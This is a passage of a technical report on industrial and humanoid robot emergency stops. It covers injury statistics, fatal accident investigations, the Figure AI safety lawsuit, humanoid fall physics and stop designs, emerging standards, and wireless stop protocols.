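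Non-fatal injuries are more common than deaths, and the records of them are more varied. Since January 2015, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required employers to report any work-related amputation, hospital admission or loss of an eye within 24 hours. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in these reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly caused fractures of the legs and feet. The reports cover only employers under federal OSHA, so they leave out Michigan, which runs its own programme. Michigan and Ohio had the most deaths in Layne's count.

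The largest collection of records comes from Ohio's state insurer for work injuries, which covers about two-thirds of the state's workers. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims involving robots. Most were minor, and 85% of the injured workers missed no more than a week of work. Six claims for permanent total disability accounted for about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

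| Record | Period | Cases | Fixed robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US work deaths | 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 (83%) | 7 (17%) |
| Severe injuries reported to federal OSHA | 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 (70%) | 23 (30%) |
| Ohio compensation claims | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 (87%) | 64 (6%) |

Mobile robots' share is largest in the most recent of the three series. This may reflect the spread of driverless vehicles in warehouses, but the series use different thresholds and search words, so the comparison is weak.

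*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

Many of these injuries are unrelated to stopping a robot. In Ohio, 222 claims came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, and 114 from falls, slips and trips, which together make up 31% of the total. In 202 claims, the robot had no power when the injury happened.

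Suresh and colleagues also class three-quarters of the claims as collaborative, but that category includes ordinary assembly, material handling and welding, so the figure doesn't measure how often fenceless robots were involved. Robots built to work without fences were rare in the early years of the period. Only 31% of the claims clearly involved a robot without a cage, and for more than half, the descriptions didn't make clear whether the robot had a cage.

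Robot claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues think better standards and technology contributed, which is plausible, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for all employers. Fewer factory workers, or the pandemic shutdowns of 2020, would also have reduced the number of claims. No injury series records the hours people spent near robots, so the counts cannot be compared with the hourly failure rates calculated for stop circuits.

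### Clearing a fault

Someone was doing maintenance on the robot in at least 24 of the 41 US deaths. The description includes the task for 17 of these deaths, and in 12 of those 17 it was freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

Such jobs often begin with a machine that has already stopped. The casting arm from the earlier examples might halt because a casting has jammed in front of a sensor. When a technician goes in and pulls the casting out, the sensor detects a clear path, which is the signal the program needs to continue, so the technician unknowingly restarts the arm. Layne describes an investigated death in which someone accidentally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform struck the worker.

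Maintenance was recorded in 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and in 16 of the 22 after that. Layne cautions that the later descriptions are more detailed, and include the type of robot in 91% of cases, compared with 53% before. Maintenance may therefore not have become more dangerous, and the true share of deaths involving it over the whole period could be well above the recorded 24 in 41.

For traditional robots, Layne advises enforcing the guarded area and, for non-routine work, shutting off the power completely and locking it off. An emergency stop does not replace this lockout.

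### Four accidents and their stop buttons

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigates individual deaths, and several states run similar programmes. Their reports on four accidents give enough detail to consider what an emergency stop did or could have done.

| Accident | Was there an emergency stop? | Could the worker reach it? | Did the worker press it? | Could pressing it have helped? |
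|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die-casting robot, 1984 | The report mentions none | Unknown | Unknown | Perhaps, before the robot pinned him |
| Gantry robot, 2001 | The report mentions none | The controls were on a platform he had left | No sign of it | Only before he climbed up |
| Driverless forklift, 2015 | Yes | Probably | Investigators believe not | Yes, and he had time |
| Demolition machine, undated | Yes | Probably | No | Yes, before he moved the cable |

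NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes the death of a 34-year-old operator at a die-casting plant. His robot, a Unimate, took castings out of a machine, dipped them in a tank and fed them to a press. The gate in the safety rail had an interlock, but the barrier had gaps of 81 and 48 centimetres. He went through one of them or over the rail, so the gate never opened and the interlock did not trip. The rear of the robot pushed him against a steel post, and the robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest.

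A colleague at the next machine couldn't see the trapped man and noticed only an air hose hissing steadily for 10 to 15 minutes. Other workers then struggled with the robot's teach pendant and gave up. The plant's director of manufacturing finally used a pendant from another robot to free the man, who died five days later. A stop button would have been of little use by then because the arm had already stalled. The man needed somebody to move it off him, or a stop that also released the hydraulic pressure.

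The worker had completed the manufacturer's course three weeks earlier, and colleagues had seen him inside the rail before with the robot running. NIOSH thought his behaviour might have been the major factor. The employer drew a better lesson and installed a fence that closed the gaps. NIOSH's training advice, "If the robot is stopped, don't assume that it will remain stopped", also applies to most of the maintenance deaths.

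In the next case, a worker reached a robot without opening its interlocked gate. MIFACE's *Mold Setter's Head Struck By a Cycling Single-side Gantry Robot*, from Michigan's investigation programme, describes a 29-year-old who returned to an injection-moulding machine after clocking out, apparently to look for borrowed tools. A camera recorded him looking through the closed operator gate for about 12 seconds. Opening the gate would have stopped the robot's cycle. Instead he climbed onto a guard about 4.6 metres above the floor and put his head between the robot's arm and its frame. The robot crushed his head when it moved to fetch the next part, which it did about every 50 seconds.

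All the controls were on the platform beside the gate, and he would have had almost no time to react anyway. The company had added the robot six to eight months earlier without a risk assessment. It had told employees to keep out of the area but had put no guard around the robot's path.

An emergency stop would most clearly have saved a life in the 2015 accident described by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*. A driverless forklift at a water-bottling company in Washington State sounded an alarm and stopped when its sensors detected an object in its path, then resumed by itself once the object was gone. The manufacturer therefore required people to put the vehicle into emergency stop before removing anything.

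A 45-year-old dock coordinator heard the alarm. Investigators believe he tried to pull a piece of plastic off the raised forks without using the emergency stop, while bending or kneeling under them, outside the sensor's view. When the plastic came off, the vehicle resumed work and the forks came down on him.

He had time to press the button, and nothing suggests it was faulty. But the design relied on someone remembering, during a routine chore, to stop a machine that was already standing still. A sensor stop that held until a person reset it would have removed that reliance, but the vehicle would also have sat idle until reset every time somebody walked across its path. The investigators recommended written procedures, training and spot checks, all of which leave the automatic restart in place.

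Schoonover and colleagues also describe an injury to a demolition machine operator who wore the remote control at his waist. While moving the power cable, he bumped the control against the machine, which triggered a movement that pinned him between one of the machine's stabilising legs and a wall. Here too, using the emergency stop before touching the cable would have prevented the movement.

None of these reports describes a stop that failed after someone pressed it, but four cases are too few to show that such failures are rare. Even if half of all robot accidents involved a failed stop, a random sample of four would include none about one time in sixteen.

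Two other reports illustrate how much depends on the position of the controls. In a robot cell described by Michigan State University, the teach pendants lay on the far side of the gate, and employees would have had to cross the cell to fetch them. The state regulator cited the employer for failing to protect people from the robot's movements. CDC's *Machinist Dies* concerns a milling machine that takes workpieces 15 metres long. The firm asked afterwards whether it could put an emergency stop on the remote pendant. The manufacturer said it could, but that the pendant had to stay connected at the side of the machine during a full program.

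The Californian CA/FACE report *Supervisor has head crushed by an injection molding machine* describes a victim who had switched the machine off at the operator's panel before he started work. The emergency stop would have cut both the hydraulic pump and the electrical power, but the investigators could not establish whether he had used it.

### Stops and faults that leave no record

An emergency stop that works in time produces no injury, and so no compensation claim or OSHA report. If people at a plant press the button in real danger 100 times, and 99 times the machine stops before it hurts anyone, the injury records will hold only the one case in which the stop seems to have been useless. Injury records therefore cannot show how often emergency stops succeed.

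Faults that hurt nobody are also missing from injury records. They become known, if at all, through manufacturers' notices to customers, such as the 2025 Universal Robots notice about overly harsh stops. A search of injury descriptions for the word "robot" would not have found that fault unless a joint had broken and hurt someone.

Deliberate interference can also go unrecorded in injury statistics. Programmable safety systems can themselves be targets. In 2017 intruders reached the programmable safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, and the plant shut down. The US Treasury later imposed sanctions on a Russian government research institute over the attack.

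### The Figure AI lawsuit

Nearly all of these records concern arms bolted to the floor, and Layne's series ends in 2017. They contain almost no evidence about humanoid robots. One of the few public documents on emergency stops in humanoids comes from a lawsuit.

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). According to DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of the complaint, Gruendel alleges that he urged the company in writing to maintain a certified emergency stop and objected when it discontinued its safety certification efforts. He also alleges that the Figure 02 robot exerted far more force in impact tests than it takes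 to fracture an adult's skull, and that the company removed a safety feature for the sake of appearance. Figure AI dismissed him on 2 September 2025, days after his most detailed warnings.

Figure AI denies the claims and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, as Ngo (2025) reports in *Engineer says he was fired*. Mike Kalil's blog post *'Skull-Cracking Force'* quotes a fuller statement in which the company calls the allegations falsehoods and promises to discredit them in court. Accounts published by early December 2025 report only the complaint and the denial, and no ruling appears to have followed.

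Gruendel also alleges that Figure AI had no formal system for logging incidents and near misses, and that a robot once struck a refrigerator hard enough to leave a deep dent, narrowly missing an employee. If he is right, the public knows of the episode only because he sued.

Even a judgment for Gruendel might not settle whether the robot's emergency stop was adequate, because his claims are about retaliation. Under one of the California laws he relies on, an employee need only have reasonably believed that the information he disclosed showed a breach of the law. Under another, the court presumes retaliation if the dismissal comes within 90 days of the complaint, unless the employer rebuts it. He could therefore win without proving that the robot was dangerous. Figure AI could defeat the claims by showing that it had other reasons to dismiss him.

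## Robots that need power to stay upright

The Figure AI lawsuit concerns robots that walk on two legs, which can fall when an emergency stop cuts their power. When a category 0 stop removes power from an arm bolted to the floor, the arm's brakes hold it up. A humanoid, a robot with a roughly human body, is usually actively balanced, meaning its motors have to keep correcting its posture, and without power it falls.

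### How fast a humanoid falls

In the simplest model, the robot is a rigid pole that pivots at its feet, with all its mass at one point at a height *h*. If it leans by an angle θ, gravity makes the lean grow at an increasing rate:

θ″ = (*g*/*h*) sin θ

While the lean is small, it grows roughly as θ₀ cosh(*t*√(*g*/*h*)), where θ₀ is the starting lean. With the centre of mass at a height *h* of 0.9 metres and a starting lean of 1 degree, the robot leans less than 3 degrees after half a second and about 14 degrees after one second. It reaches 45 degrees after 1.4 seconds and hits the floor about 0.2 seconds later.

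A 70-kilogram robot releases about 620 joules of potential energy (*mgh*) as it falls. If its mass is spread along a body 1.7 metres tall, the fall takes slightly longer than if the mass were concentrated at one point, and the top of the head lands at about 7 metres per second, the speed of an object dropped from 2.5 metres.

Real robots also fold at the knees, so the head usually lands more slowly and closer to the feet, although the fall releases almost as much energy. Spring-applied brakes in the leg joints would prevent the folding and make the robot fall more like the rigid pole.

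A walking robot falls sooner than one standing still because it is already moving. Each step catches the fall that the previous step began, and a category 0 stop prevents the next step. If the power goes off as the body passes over the standing foot at 1 metre per second, the robot is leaning at 45 degrees about half a second later.

### What the IEEE study group found

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports the findings of a study group at the IEEE, an international association of engineers. The group worked for 18 months, according to Prather's slides *The Future of Humanoid Standards*. The group puts the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, close to the robot in the calculation.

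The group found that the specialised robot safety standards assume a base that is either fixed or stable without power. Braking every joint of a humanoid and switching off the power does not necessarily produce a safe state, and designers have to assume that a locked pose is unstable. One American standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08-1, does not exclude legged machines, but the only cause of tipping it covers is a load that is too heavy or too far from the base.

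Performance levels and safety integrity levels are also poorly suited to balance, because they are based on the hourly failure rate of components. A humanoid can fall over even when every component is working, for example because the floor is slippery or someone bumps into it. Prather and Keller argue that engineers should measure how often a balancing function succeeds in given conditions, as makers of automated vehicles do for driving functions.

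A robot may also need to take a step or swing an arm to stop, and either movement could hit someone. Most safety standards forbid a stop from creating new hazards. The group found no published test methods specifically for humanoids and suggested several, including one in which testers topple the robot and measure the force of its landing.

### A humanoid in a safety-rated cell

In August 2026 four Siemens engineers (Ding, Cui and colleagues) published *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, an attempt to find out how far the existing methods apply. They built a 3 by 1.5 metre cell around a G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. The robot walked between two stations along a conveyor, picking up and dropping a one-inch cube. The conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

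Breaking the light curtain or pressing the emergency stop sends a signal to a safety controller, which passes a stop message to the robot by radio. A program on the robot's computer receives the message and sends a halt command to the walking software. The robot then stands still, balancing under power, until an operator resets the system.

Ding and colleagues compared this chain with a Siemens reference design for an ordinary emergency stop.

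| Part of the chain | Reference design | Its dangerous failures per hour | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency-stop button | 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ | Light curtain, button and input module; established methods apply |
| Evaluation | Input module, safety controller and output module | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Safety controller; established methods apply |
| Reaction | Two contactors that cut the power | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | The robot's computer and balancing software; no established method |

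The reference design has a total of about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, well within the limit for PL e. That figure does not apply to the humanoid cell, whose failure rates the engineers have not yet calculated. They claim only that detection and evaluation use parts capable of PL e and can be assessed with established methods.

The robot's reaction lies outside that boundary for several reasons. The G1's onboard computer is ordinary commercial hardware without a safety rating. Its balancing software is proprietary, and nobody has established how often it fails dangerously or how it behaves after a fault. No standard specifies how a biped should stop. The G1 also has to keep sensing and calculating to stay upright, whereas the contactors in the reference design only have to open.

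The stop category is also unsettled. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the halt to category 1, but say it fits category 2 because the power stays on. The standards do not allow category 2 for emergency stops.

The uncertified part, bringing the robot to rest, also takes most of the time. It needs 0.3 to 1 second, while the light curtain, input module, safety controller and radio link together need up to 0.1 seconds in normal operation. The engineers put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, using the measured radio delay of at most 39 milliseconds. But the system tolerates a delay of up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as lost, which would raise the worst case to nearly 1.3 seconds.

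A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds and 2 metres in 1.3 seconds. Both distances exceed the cell's shorter side, and the robot may also be walking towards the person.

The engineers planned 20 to 30 trials of each of eight situations, including someone breaking the light curtain while the robot walked. So far they have reported results only for a lost radio link. They cut the link in four ways, three times each, and the G1 came to a stable stand every time in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. These results are encouraging, but a robot that falls in one stop out of five would still pass all twelve trials about 7% of the time.

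### When a humanoid can no longer stop

A robot on one leg cannot just freeze. Ding and colleagues explain that it must first finish its step and put its foot at the capture point, where the foot has to land for the body to come to rest above it. In the pole model, this point lies *v*√(*h*/*g*) ahead of the centre of mass. For the example robot, that is 30 centimetres at a walking speed of 1 metre per second and 90 centimetres at 3 metres per second, a very long step for a body of that size. Braking too hard can also topple the robot.

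Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained software to stop a G1 humanoid from whatever it was doing. In simulation, they started the robot in poses and at speeds taken from recordings of human movement, and it stopped without falling in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second and dropped between 2 and 3.

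This result also illustrates the study group's point about failure rates. If a robot has to stop once a day and falls in 3.6% of its stops, it has about 1.5 × 10⁻³ dangerous failures per hour, 1,500 times the upper limit for PL d. The comparison is rough, since a factory robot would start from fewer awkward poses, but even a large improvement would leave the rate far above the limit.

Because some stops are bound to fail, the researchers added two small neural networks that estimate whether a stop is still possible. One predicts the probability of success and the other scores the danger of falling. The robot tries to stop on its feet only if both estimates have been favorable at each of the last five checks, which together take about a tenth of a second. Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the motors resist movement but do not hold a position, and it sinks to the floor.

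In a separate simulated test of 16,161 stops, the stopping software on its own failed 797 times. The estimators wrongly approved 31 of those 797 attempts. They also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. With the estimators, the robot therefore goes to the floor 2,288 times instead of 797, but all but 31 of these are damped collapses. Whether that is safer depends on how much gentler a damped collapse is than an ordinary fall, and Long and colleagues left the design of a good fall to others.

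They also ran 150 trials on a real G1, 30 for each of five movements, triggering the stop near the riskiest moment. The robot failed three times in the easiest movement and 28 times in the hardest. They give conflicting figures for the second hardest, with one failure in 30 in one place and a 50% failure rate in another. They did not record the robot's pose, so they inferred each fall from the output of the same estimators the trials were meant to check.

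Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, use a similar prediction earlier, in a monitor that runs throughout the task and triggers a stop before the robot reaches a state from which it could no longer stop safely. Their G1 robot took an object from a conveyor cart and carried it elsewhere. In simulation, stopping would have led to a collision or a fall at about 28% of the moments they sampled evenly across the task. In most of these cases the legs stood still and the upper body hit something as the robot returned to its standing pose.

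The researchers give a weak argument that their monitor can meet SIL 2, based on one setting that detected more than 99% of unsafe states. That setting also flagged 38% of safe states as unsafe, and detection fell to 94% on five new recordings from the real robot. A SIL also covers hardware failures and how engineers develop the software, which detection accuracy does not measure.

The recordings came from a real robot, but the researchers simulated the stops. The three studies therefore report only 162 physical stops, all on the same robot model, and no one pressed an emergency stop in any of them. Siemens employees wrote the first study and co-wrote the third, and Siemens sells the kind of safety controller used in the cell.

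### Five ways to make the stop safe

The designs differ mainly in how much has to keep working after the stop signal, and for how long.

| Design | What must still work | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still under power | Sensors, motors, drives and balancing software, until someone resets the robot | The robot falls or keeps moving |
| Crouch or sit, then cut the power | The same parts, but only until the robot is down | The robot falls from wherever it has got to |
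| Damped collapse | The joint drives, and any software that decides when to collapse | The robot falls without damping |
| Exclusion zone | A fence and gate interlock, or sensors that detect people | Someone may be within reach of a fall |
| Stable base | The wheel brakes | The robot may roll, but it stays upright |

Crouching or sitting before the power goes off reduces the energy that a fall can release. If the example robot lowers its centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.3 metres, about 200 joules remain instead of 620. Once it rests on the floor, it needs no software to stay there. A robot on a staircase, or one carrying a heavy box, may have no safe way to sit.

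The American company Agility Robotics has moved towards this design with its humanoid, Digit. In *Built for the Real World*, the company says that an early version had only a remote emergency stop. It then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell whenever it had trouble communicating with that controller. Agility later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, when someone presses the button, the motors keep their power until the robot has stopped without falling.

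Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit's onboard safety controller meets PL d. That grade covers the controller's safety functions, but not the software that keeps Digit upright while it stops. The Siemens engineers could not assess the equivalent software on the G1.

In September 2026 Agility introduced Digit 5, which it says can work near people without barriers. According to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal, the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people and can stop or sit to avoid a collision. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation at nine customer sites, but its own account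 does not include the number of stops or falls. The earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence about working beside people.

A damped collapse needs less software than sitting, but in the version that Long and colleagues tested, the joint drives still need power. Short-circuiting the motor windings could probably provide some damping without power, because a permanent-magnet motor then resists being turned. Either way, the robot and anything it was carrying end up on the floor.

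An exclusion zone keeps people out of reach of a falling robot. Prather and Keller give the example of a circle with a radius equal to the robot's height, stretched in the direction the robot is moving, but stress that they are not proposing this as a requirement. With a fence at that distance, a category 0 stop becomes acceptable again, and it needs no balancing software. However, fences take up floor space and remove much of the reason for buying a humanoid. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that a warehouse cannot surround each of 150 robots with its own 10-by-20 enclosure (presumably in feet).

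The zone grows if sensors replace the fence. If the example robot walks towards a person at 1 metre per second and needs 1.1 seconds to stop, it covers 1.1 metres in that time while the person covers 1.8 metres towards the robot. The robot could then fall another 1.7 metres, so the sensors have to react when the two are 4.6 metres apart.

A wheeled base with a low centre of mass avoids most of this, because the robot stays upright when the power goes off. It can still tip if it brakes too hard. If the front wheels are 30 centimetres ahead of a centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, the rear wheels start to lift when the robot decelerates faster than about 3.3 metres per second squared. A robot that balances on two wheels falls over when the power goes off, as a humanoid does.

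### Should the power stay on?

The case for keeping the power on is strongest for protective stops. In a shared workspace, people may trigger these stops many times a day, often while close enough for a falling robot to hit them. If every stop made a 70-kilogram robot fall, the stops would cause more danger than they prevented, and repair costs would tempt plant operators to disable the sensors. The few physical trials also suggest that a properly working robot walking at moderate speed usually stops without falling.

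However, a halt under power relies on the computer that may be the reason for the stop. If a fault in the balancing software makes a humanoid swing its arms violently, the emergency stop sends the same software a command to stand still, which the faulty software may not carry out. An intruder who had taken over the onboard computer could ignore the command. A halt under power is therefore not a controller-independent stop under the definition used for robot arms.

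A robot that stays powered to remain upright after a stop can still push on someone trapped under or against it. It can also stay standing only as long as its battery lasts, which on Digit 5 is about 90 minutes of operation.

A timer could limit the reliance on software, as in a category 1 stop of a robot arm. The balancing software would have perhaps two seconds to sit the robot down. The safety controller would then apply safe torque off in every joint, whether or not the robot had sat down. A faulty robot that kept walking at 1 metre per second could travel 2 metres in that time and then fall another 1.7, so people would need to be at least 3.7 metres away to be sure of avoiding it.

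For robots that work near people, this kind of stop seems better than standing indefinitely, because the last step does not depend on the balancing software. For robots behind a fence, cutting the power at once is simpler and more reliable. The timer does not protect a person who is within arm's reach when the software fails. None of the three studies tested this kind of stop.

### ISO 25785-1

The planned standard for these machines is ISO 25785-1. ISO explained in its proposal that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots with actively controlled stability, and that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around. According to Automation World, the new standard was proposed by Agility, which sells these robots and says it is helping to write the standard. This is common in standards work, and few others have experience of running humanoids in factories.

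The draft applies to legged, wheeled and other robots that could become unstable without power, in workplaces closed to the public. It excludes robots that a person steers entirely by remote control, and it does not address the hazards of dangerous loads such as molten metal. A second part will cover installing the robots in a particular workplace.

In mid-2026 ISO listed the document at stage 30.20, meaning the committee had begun consulting its members on a draft. It appears not to have advanced further by early December. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which suggests publication around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in March 2026 to adopt the document as a European standard.

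China's industry ministry has drafted a guideline that calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including some on safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

Claims Journal reports that Agility plans to expand in Europe from early 2027, more than a year before ISO 25785-1 is due. Until the standard is published, a manufacturer that wants to run a humanoid without a fence has to justify the robot's stop design through its own risk assessment.

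## Stopping a whole fleet: wiring, radio links and batteries

The stops described so far act on one robot. Designers of a plant with many robots must also decide how many of them one button should stop and, if the robots are mobile and run on batteries, how the stop signal will reach them.

### How far one button reaches

In the casting cell, pressing the button makes a safety relay remove the 24-volt signal from the STO inputs of the arm's drives. An electrician can connect the conveyor's drive to the same relay so that the button stops both the arm and the conveyor. On a line of ten such cells, a safety controller can replace the relays, and engineers can then change which machines a button stops by editing the program, without rewiring.

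An emergency stop's span of control can be part of a machine, a whole machine or a group of machines. To choose the span, Control Design suggests considering what a person can see of the machine, whether they would notice a danger by sight, noise or smell, how people are likely to be exposed, any safety implications of the production process, and nearby hazards.

An emergency stop needs to cover at least the neighbouring hazards. If a conveyor beside a robot arm catches someone's sleeve, a button that stops only the arm leaves the belt pulling.

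Lost production is the main reason not to make each button stop a much wider area. Suppose each of the ten cells needs one emergency stop a month and takes 20 minutes to restart. If every button stops only its own cell, the line loses 200 cell-minutes a month. If every button stops all ten cells, it loses 2,000.

People may also be slower to press a stop button that covers many machines, because a false alarm would stop them all. In the decision formula that Helander and colleagues used, a tenfold rise in the loss from a false alarm can raise the threshold for pressing nearly tenfold, although people adjust less in practice. The button experiments of the 1980s involved one robot at a time, so they did not measure this effect.

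A narrow span is also risky, because a person in a hurry may press the button for the wrong cell. In one reasonable layout, each button stops its own cell and everything that can reach into it, and a few clearly labelled buttons stop the whole line.

### Robots that carry their own power

As a last resort, someone can cut power to every fixed arm in a plant by opening the main switch, but this doesn't work for battery vehicles because they have no shared supply.

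A 48-volt, 100-amp-hour battery holds 4.8 kilowatt-hours, or about 17 million joules. A vehicle that weighs 500 kilograms with its load has 1,000 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second, so the battery holds enough energy to bring it up to that speed about 17,000 times. If the vehicle uses 500 watts on average, it can drive for more than nine hours after the mains fails.

The parts that stop the vehicle therefore have to be on board. The vehicle can have safe torque off in the wheel drives, spring-applied brakes, a scanner and a button on the chassis, all connected by ordinary wires. But a person has to be beside the vehicle to press the button, and a vehicle travelling at 2 metres per second is faster than the 1.6 metres per second walking speed that ISO 13855 assumes.

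The battery also stays charged after the stop. Amazon's *SRBRS Safety System Hardware Manual* (2021), for a radio vest worn by its warehouse staff, warns that the vest's lithium-ion battery may rupture or ignite if pierced or struck. A vehicle with a similar but much larger battery could burn after a collision even if its emergency stop worked. The scope of ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023), the current standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes requirements for power sources.

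### A wireless stop, step by step

Wireless stops imitate the wired emergency-stop loop by sending a stream of messages in place of the current, so the machine stops if the messages stop. If the transmitter sent a message only when someone pressed the button, a flat battery would disable the button without anyone noticing.

In this example, the button unit sends a "run" message every 20 milliseconds. A receiver on the vehicle checks each one and keeps the STO inputs at 24 volts as long as valid messages arrive. When someone presses the button, the unit sends "stop" instead, and the receiver removes the voltage. The draft second edition of IEC 62745, the standard for cableless machine controls, calls this an active stop (IEC, 2025). Even if the radio link loses one message in ten, the stop message gets through within 60 milliseconds 99.9% of the time, and the vehicle travels at most 12 centimetres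 before it starts to brake.

If the messages stop, the receiver waits for a fixed time and then removes the voltage by itself. The IEC calls this a passive stop and lists causes such as a vehicle out of range, a flat battery and electromagnetic interference.

The receiver also has to reject incorrect messages. *Safety Integration in Mobile Machines* (2026), from HMS Networks, a maker of industrial communication equipment, explains the usual approach, known as the black channel. Designers assume that the network is unreliable and put all the checks in a safety protocol, such as CIP Safety or PROFIsafe, at both ends.

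| Fault | Check at the receiver |
|---|---|
| Interference changes some of the bits | A checksum calculated from the contents |
| The network delivers an old message again | A counter that must advance |
| A message arrives late | A time limit |
| The message was for another vehicle | An address |
| Someone forges a message | An authentication code that requires a secret key |

The prototype in *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (2024) uses both a checksum and an authentication code. The checksum is enough to detect random errors, but anyone can calculate one for a forged message.

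A receiver that only looks for gaps between messages can miss a delay. Suppose a congested network delivers every message two seconds late, but in the right order and 20 milliseconds apart. The receiver finds no gaps, and when someone presses the button, the vehicle drives another 4 metres before the stop message arrives. A two-way exchange detects the delay. The vehicle sends a number, and the button unit has to return it within the time limit.

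The draft standard also allows undetected message errors to contribute at most 1% of the stop function's PFH, which is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for a function that only just meets PL c. At 180,000 messages an hour, the chance of a wrong message passing the checks must be below about 1.7 × 10⁻¹³. The formula also multiplies by the number of receivers, so the limit falls to about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ for a button that serves 1,000 vehicles.

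### How long to wait before stopping

A designer has to choose how many missing messages should trigger the passive stop. If the limit is ten, the receiver waits 200 milliseconds, and a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second travels another 0.4 metres before it begins to brake.

A shorter wait produces more false stops. Each robot should receive 4.32 million messages a day. If each message independently has a 10% chance of being lost, the chance that one arrives and the next *n* do not is 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ. The table applies this to 1,000 robots running around the clock.

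| Missing messages before a stop | Extra travel at 2 m/s | False stops a day in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 m | 39,000 |
| 8 | 0.32 m | 39 |
| 10 | 0.40 m | 0.4 |
| 12 | 0.48 m | 0.004 |

On these assumptions the choice is easy, because each additional message adds 4 centimetres and cuts false stops by a factor of ten. The weakest assumption is that losses are independent, since a metal rack between the robot and the antenna blocks many messages in a row.

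Suppose the average loss stays at 10%, but after each lost message the next one has a 50% chance of being lost too. Each robot then has 216,000 bursts of lost messages a day, and one burst in 512 lasts for ten messages or more, so every robot would stop about 420 times a day. To get back to 0.4 false stops a day across the whole fleet, the robots would have to wait for 30 missing messages in a row before stopping, which adds 1.2 metres of travel instead of 0.4 metres.

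Real networks lose messages in bursts. According to HMS Networks, delays can be well above 100 milliseconds, and a robot driving through a building has to switch between access points. The company warns that repeated loss often leads to unnecessary stops. If an access point fails, every robot that relies on it stops at once.

Engineers therefore need to base the timeout on the longest gaps measured on the actual floor, with the racks full and the robots moving, rather than on an average loss rate. A slower vehicle travels less far during a long timeout. At 0.5 metres per second, a wait of 600 milliseconds adds 30 centimetres. Another option is a separate radio system. Conductix, which sells one, argues that site Wi-Fi is often too heavily loaded to guarantee transmission.

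The Conductix system also sets a span of control for radio stops by giving each zone of the building its own transmitter and channel. A robot changes channel when it drives into the next zone. Without an arrangement like this, a button by the loading dock might stop a vehicle at the far end of the building and miss one that has just arrived at the dock.

### Rules for buttons without cables

A portable stop button can confuse bystanders in a way that a fixed one cannot. Hoist Magazine describes someone who sees an emergency developing and finds a cableless controller lying beside a machine. That person cannot tell whether it is switched on or which machine it controls, and may lose time pressing its buttons.

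Clause 4.6 of ISO 13850 (ISO, 2015) covers portable control stations and includes a subclause on resetting cableless ones. The standard also requires measures to prevent people from confusing active and inactive stop buttons. One permitted measure is a button that changes colour when it is active. *Use of illumination to differentiate between active and inactive emergency stop devices* (2019), from the German accident insurers' research institute IFA, explains the requirements for such buttons. The worse fault is a lit button that does nothing, so the circuit that monitors the light must be as reliable as the emergency stop itself. If a hand-held button goes dark while it still works, people may fail to use it, but IFA considers this less serious and accepts monitoring one performance level (PL) lower, though not below PL c.

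IFA's reasoning assumes that there are fixed buttons too. The IEC draft also states that a wireless button may not be a machine's only emergency stop. It sets a minimum of PL c with safety category 3, or SIL 1 with tolerance of one hardware fault. A vehicle must not move just because the link is restored. Before it moves, its receiver must get a "neutral" message that commands no movement, and then someone must take a deliberate action, such as releasing a control and pressing it again. FME (2024), a Dutch industry association, adds that a restored connection must not reset an emergency stop either.

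IEC (2017) is the edition now in force. Voting on the draft closed in February 2026, and the European version is due in June 2027.

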